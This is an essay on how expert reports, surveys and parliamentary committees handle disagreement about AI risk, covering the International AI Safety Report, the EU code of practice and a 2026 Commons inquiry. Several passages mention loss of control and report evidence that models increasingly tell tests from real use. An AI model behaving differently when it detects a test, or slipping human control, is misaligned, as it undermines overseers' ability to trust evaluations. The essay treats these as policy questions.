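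### Publishing every answer

A combined figure of 0.30% could come from ten experts who all said 0.30%, or from eight who said 0.1% and two who said 20%. A minister should treat these cases differently. Asking more questions may add little in the first case, but in the second somebody is badly wrong, and it might be easy to find out who.

The best reason to give a single figure is that some decisions require one. American aviation regulators, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and Murray and colleagues hope AI regulators will eventually be able to set thresholds too. A single figure is also easier to compare with other risks. And if a ministry publishes every answer, journalists can pick the one that makes the best headline, probably 20%.

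The ministry can still publish the individual answers alongside the combined figure. It can list all the answers if there are ten experts, or chart them if there are several hundred and give the share above and below a few thresholds. It should also include the experts' reasons, because readers can't judge the 20% estimates without them. In this example, two sentences would be enough: "Eight of the ten experts put the chance at 0.1% and two put it at 20%. Their disagreement is almost entirely about whether an amateur could do the laboratory work."

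If the ministry also wants a combined figure, it should choose the formula and any weights before it sees the experts' answers. Otherwise officials can choose the formula that gives the result they want, such as the median for a reassuring report or the mean to support a bigger budget.

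## Expert reports, drafting groups and recorded dissent

A survey team can publish every answer it receives, but a group writing a single report must settle on its wording, and any view left out of the text is lost. Which views appear depends largely on who is in the group, who drafts the report, and what members can do when they are overruled.

### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known text of this kind grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Six months later, a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). It had 75 contributors. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated a member of an advisory panel, which helped to shape the report's scope and later commented on the full draft. Bengio and the writers had full discretion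 over the content, so a seat on the panel gave a government a say but no veto. (Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, which gives each of them much more power over the wording.)

Some governments nominated academics and others sent officials, while Japan's nominee worked for Sony. The senior advisers held a wide range of views. They included Stuart Russell, who has warned for years about losing control of AI; Arvind Narayanan, who is known for criticising inflated claims about the technology; and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer AI Impacts' questions about extinction.

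Bengio and his colleagues gave loss of control about three pages of a 27-page chapter on risks, roughly as much as the labour market and slightly more than bias. They wrote that researchers disagreed about the likelihood of large-scale job losses, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. They attributed much of the disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks and how well those efforts would work. This helps policymakers, who can investigate at least some of those points. Bengio and his colleagues didn't report how many of the 75 experts held each view.

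On a page headed "Differing views" near the end of the report, the Irish panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, objected that the report's tone was too negative. Because he is named, readers can look him up and decide how much weight to give his objection.

Part of what he disliked followed from an earlier decision about the report's scope. Its stated purpose was to identify risks and evaluate ways to reduce them, and it did not attempt a full assessment of AI's benefits. A report with that scope will sound gloomy even if every sentence is fair. Someone who wants a different tone has to get the scope changed, months before there is any text to dissent from.

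The page of differing views can't have covered all the disagreement either. The contributors acknowledged they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major", and a disclaimer stated that the report didn't represent the views of any particular individual among them. A contributor who didn't write a dissent note therefore didn't necessarily agree with everything.

### Loss of control in the 2025 and 2026 editions

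The first full edition came out in January 2025. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, sent it to the chair of a parliamentary committee with a letter that opened with the government's plans for economic growth. In that edition, Bengio's team treated loss of control as a hypothetical future danger. Some experts found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Experts broadly agreed that existing systems couldn't cause it.

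The February 2026 edition still reported that experts disagreed about the likelihood and that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. But it cited new evidence that systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Sceptics and worried readers could both accept these findings and still disagree about what they imply.

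Three positions are better than two because they include people who expect nothing terrible to happen but still want precautions. But both editions attribute each position to "some experts", which could mean three people or half the field. AI Impacts had already surveyed researchers for their estimates, so the team could at least have put survey figures next to each position, with a warning about who answers such surveys.

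The larger change between the two editions was in their coverage of present harms. The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. For 2026 the team narrowed the subject to risks emerging at the frontier of AI capabilities, and all four lost their sections. That is a reasonable way to shorten a very long report, but people had been using the broader list. In evidence to a UK parliamentary human rights committee in October 2025, a witness complained that ministers had no comprehensive plan for the current risks set out in "their own International AI Safety Report", and that a promised AI bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". That argument is harder to make using the 2026 edition, which has no separate section on bias.

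### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice is a voluntary document that describes how they can comply. Companies that signed it would have to spend money on every risk it listed as systemic, so the choice of which risks to list had practical consequences.

The European Commission's AI Office began with a public consultation in the summer of 2024, which drew about 430 submissions. Close to 1,000 participants then joined four working groups, covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical precautions, and governance. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts, and participants commented on them. Bengio chaired the group on technical precautions, and two other contributors to his interim report, Nuria Oliver and Marietje Schaake, also chaired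 groups. All three were well qualified, but their appointment meant that some of the same people helped frame the risks in both the report and the drafts.

In the first draft, from November 2024, the chairs listed six systemic risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- the automated use of AI for AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

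The third draft, in March 2025, required companies to assess only four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The chairs had moved discrimination to a second list of risks for "potential consideration", and automated AI research was no longer listed as a separate risk.

Civil society groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, protested that this made protection against discrimination optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act made a similar complaint to the Commission. Other critics objected that the list gave too much weight to extreme risks, above all loss of control, for which they saw little evidence. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the finished code, though it cited legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act.

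Both sides could cite the Act. It defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, cheap model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a large one. That is a decent reason to leave discrimination off a list meant for a handful of companies. Yet the Act's preamble includes harmful bias among the risks to watch, in the same paragraph as weapons and problems of control. The chairs had to decide because the legislators had left the choice open.

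In the final version, the chairs kept the four compulsory risks but also required companies to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. This partly answers the complaint, because a company must now consider whether its model might cause large-scale discrimination. However, the company has more freedom to conclude that this risk isn't systemic than it has with the risk of biological weapons.

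The code has no dissent notes, so someone who reads only the final version wouldn't know that discrimination was once on the compulsory list. The public drafts partly make up for this because anyone can compare them to see when a risk moved, but they don't show who asked for the change.

### Who was missing at Bletchley

Before the 2023 summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to the British prime minister. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data, coordinated the letter. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity. They argued that it concentrated on the speculative risks of the most advanced systems while marginalising the workers and communities most affected by AI, such as people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan.

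The government had deliberately limited the summit to frontier AI, arguing that other forums were dealing with the wider risks. The summit's declaration does mention bias and privacy as well as "catastrophic" harm, so it includes the critics' subjects even though few of the critics attended. Those mentions have some value, but a person who has lost a job to an algorithm could have told ministers things they wouldn't learn from the word "bias".

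Readers can easily see the letter as one camp attacking another. Bristow and colleagues describe how the same quarrel had broken out in March 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and other researchers accused them of ignoring harm the industry was already causing. People who worry about present harms tend to think the other camp has been better at getting its sympathisers into influential positions. Those who worry about catastrophe complain that critics dismiss them as alarmists without answering their arguments.

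Some of the disagreement is real. Bristow and colleagues trace much of it to different estimates of how likely an AI system is to escape human control, and some to values. One camp mostly wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the other gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. But both camps believe that technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously enough, want strong regulation and impact assessments, and worry that design flaws built in today will be hard to reverse.

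People who think extreme risk gets too much attention don't all agree on what should get more. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee called the government's fears for human existence exaggerated. According to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, the peers thought cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation mattered more. They also worried about missing an AI "goldrush", which was not the trade unions' main concern. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) adds that they saw a growing danger of big companies capturing their regulators, a fear many people on both sides of the debate would share.

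Even if talk of extinction does little to distract the public, people with compatible views still compete for places at a summit. The signatories could therefore have agreed with everything said about catastrophe and still had good reason to object to who was invited.

### The 2026 Commons inquiry

In September 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of 11 MPs, seven of them Labour, invited the big AI companies to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether companies would accept compulsory reporting of incidents such as "evidence that human control may be failing", so extreme risk was on the inquiry's agenda from the beginning.

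The hearing took place on 13 October. According to the programme, Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), there were three panels, an hour apart:

| Time | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2pm | Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving, all AI researchers or safety specialists |
| 3pm | Policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta |
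| 4pm | The director of the government's AI Security Institute and two senior officials |

Hearing the critics before the companies was a good idea. The committee explains in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that the MPs put the first panel's evidence straight to the companies. The companies heard the critics' claims within the hour, whereas a critic who submits a written warning may wait months for an answer or never get one.

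Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high". Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reports that Kokotajlo had felt pressure to soften his public statements while he worked there, and that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler, another former employee, described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous, though he accepted that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024. If they are right, some warnings from inside companies never reach a committee.

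The panels were less varied than their number suggests. Nobody on the programme represented workers or people harmed by automated decisions, and no witness was there specifically to argue that fears of extinction are overblown. Six days earlier, Ball had argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry sets the terms of this debate, and that the best counter-argument challenges the framing rather than the probabilities. He would probably see a former OpenAI researcher facing a current OpenAI executive as an argument within the industry. Still, former employees were obvious people to ask, since the MPs wanted to know whether companies could be trusted to test their own models.

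The committee published *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) on 18 November. The words "extinction" and "catastrophic" don't appear in its summary or opening chapter. The MPs cite the head of MI5 on rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. They list loss of control between misuse and cyberattacks, and warn that such risks may outpace people's ability to understand and limit them. They give no probability for any of these risks.

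Extreme risk has much more influence on the committee's recommendations. The committee identifies ten gaps in British law and policy, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment, weak controls on what companies do with models before release, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. These gaps matter most if a model could do something terrible, but an MP who thinks extinction is a fantasy could still support filling them after a year in which AI agents had broken into government systems. The committee seems to have reached agreement by writing about the powers government needs instead of how likely a catastrophe is.

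A reader can't tell how worried the MPs are. Their chair, Liam Byrne, had spoken after the hearing of "catastrophic risks that lie ahead", yet the first gap on the committee's list is that nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. Without such a definition, a future minister with the power to stop dangerous models could use it very often or never.

Another parliamentary committee had looked at AI two months earlier, with little overlap in subject. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is about harms such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. Its members heard from different people and raised different concerns, but the two committees took much the same view of who should be responsible. The human rights committee complained that developers can pass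 legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and the business committee also found the rules on liability inadequate. It proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, along with a framework of digital rights.

### Ways to protect a minority, and what can go wrong

Reserved seats are the most direct answer to the complaint about Bletchley. If a drafting group of 20 keeps four places for trade unions and affected communities, their members can object while the wording is still open. But those four can lose every vote and still be named on the cover, which lets the organisers claim the support of people who opposed the text. Bengio's disclaimer partly protects against this. Reserved seats can also reinforce the division they are meant to fix, because someone appointed as the "present harms" member may feel unable to admit that engineered viruses worry her too.

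A named dissent note solves the first problem. Suppose Helen, the microbiologist, sits on such a group, and the other 19 members vote to describe the risk of AI-designed viruses as remote. A minister would learn more from half a page by Helen explaining which laboratory step has become easier than from a vote of 19 to 1. But signing a note takes some courage, particularly for anyone whose employer sells AI. The option of writing one can also make both sides lazy, since it gives the majority less reason to compromise and Helen less reason to keep arguing.

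People most often raise the risk of false balance, presenting two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. If the 19 get one page and Helen gets another, a hurried reader will see an even split. Her note, like a policy Delphi report, should therefore state how many members hold each position.

On catastrophic AI risk, it is less clear which position would benefit unfairly from equal space. Roughly two-fifths to half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey put the chance of the worst outcomes at 10% or more, so neither group is a fringe. The objection that equal space creates false balance is strongest where the evidence is good, for example if a panel gave equal space to someone who denied that AI had improved since 2023. The objection is weak for the chance of losing control by 2050, where one confident paragraph would mislead readers more than two conflicting ones.

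Minority reports go further, because the losing side writes its own account of the whole subject. Committees of the US House of Representatives let members attach their own views to a report. Commons committees don't publish separate minority reports, but a member can propose an alternative draft, and the formal minutes record it along with any votes. The minutes of *Guardrails for growth* take up only one page, which suggests there was little dispute. A full alternative suits people who reject the framing, as Ball does, because that objection is too broad for a footnote. However, alternative reports often follow party lines, and politicians can then cite whichever report they prefer.

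Publishing the evidence lets outsiders check a text without relying on anyone inside the group. *Guardrails for growth* states that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and cites five of the inquiry's first 23 questions in a footnote. The critics on the first panel almost certainly gave those answers, and a sceptic can look them up and object that the MPs relied on one side. Publication also allowed critics to catch the Canadian government understating its task force's disagreements. But witnesses may say less if they know their employers will read the transcript, and a published archive is little help to a minority if nobody has time to search it.

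The human rights committee's report puts pressure on the government by requiring a response within two months. The business committee plans to keep its inquiry open and track its recommendations. It got an early answer on 30 November, when Byrne asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies using AI to improve AI without humans in the loop, which Byrne called a new risk of loss of control. According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read out a letter from the AI Security Institute that described how far this could go as "highly uncertain". This risk, automated AI research, had lost its separate place in the EU's code the year before.

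Byrne also writes that the prime minister took up many of his committee's principles, though a committee's chair would naturally look for signs of its influence. Governments that are required to reply can do so with a paragraph that notes the concern without changing anything. They reply to recommendations, so they don't answer views that never became recommendations.

Drafting groups could fix that last problem by printing a reply directly under each dissent note. They could have replied to Seoighe's complaint about tone in a few lines, explaining that the report covers risks, that the panel helped to shape that scope, and that covering the benefits would take another report. Readers could then have judged whether that answer was good enough.
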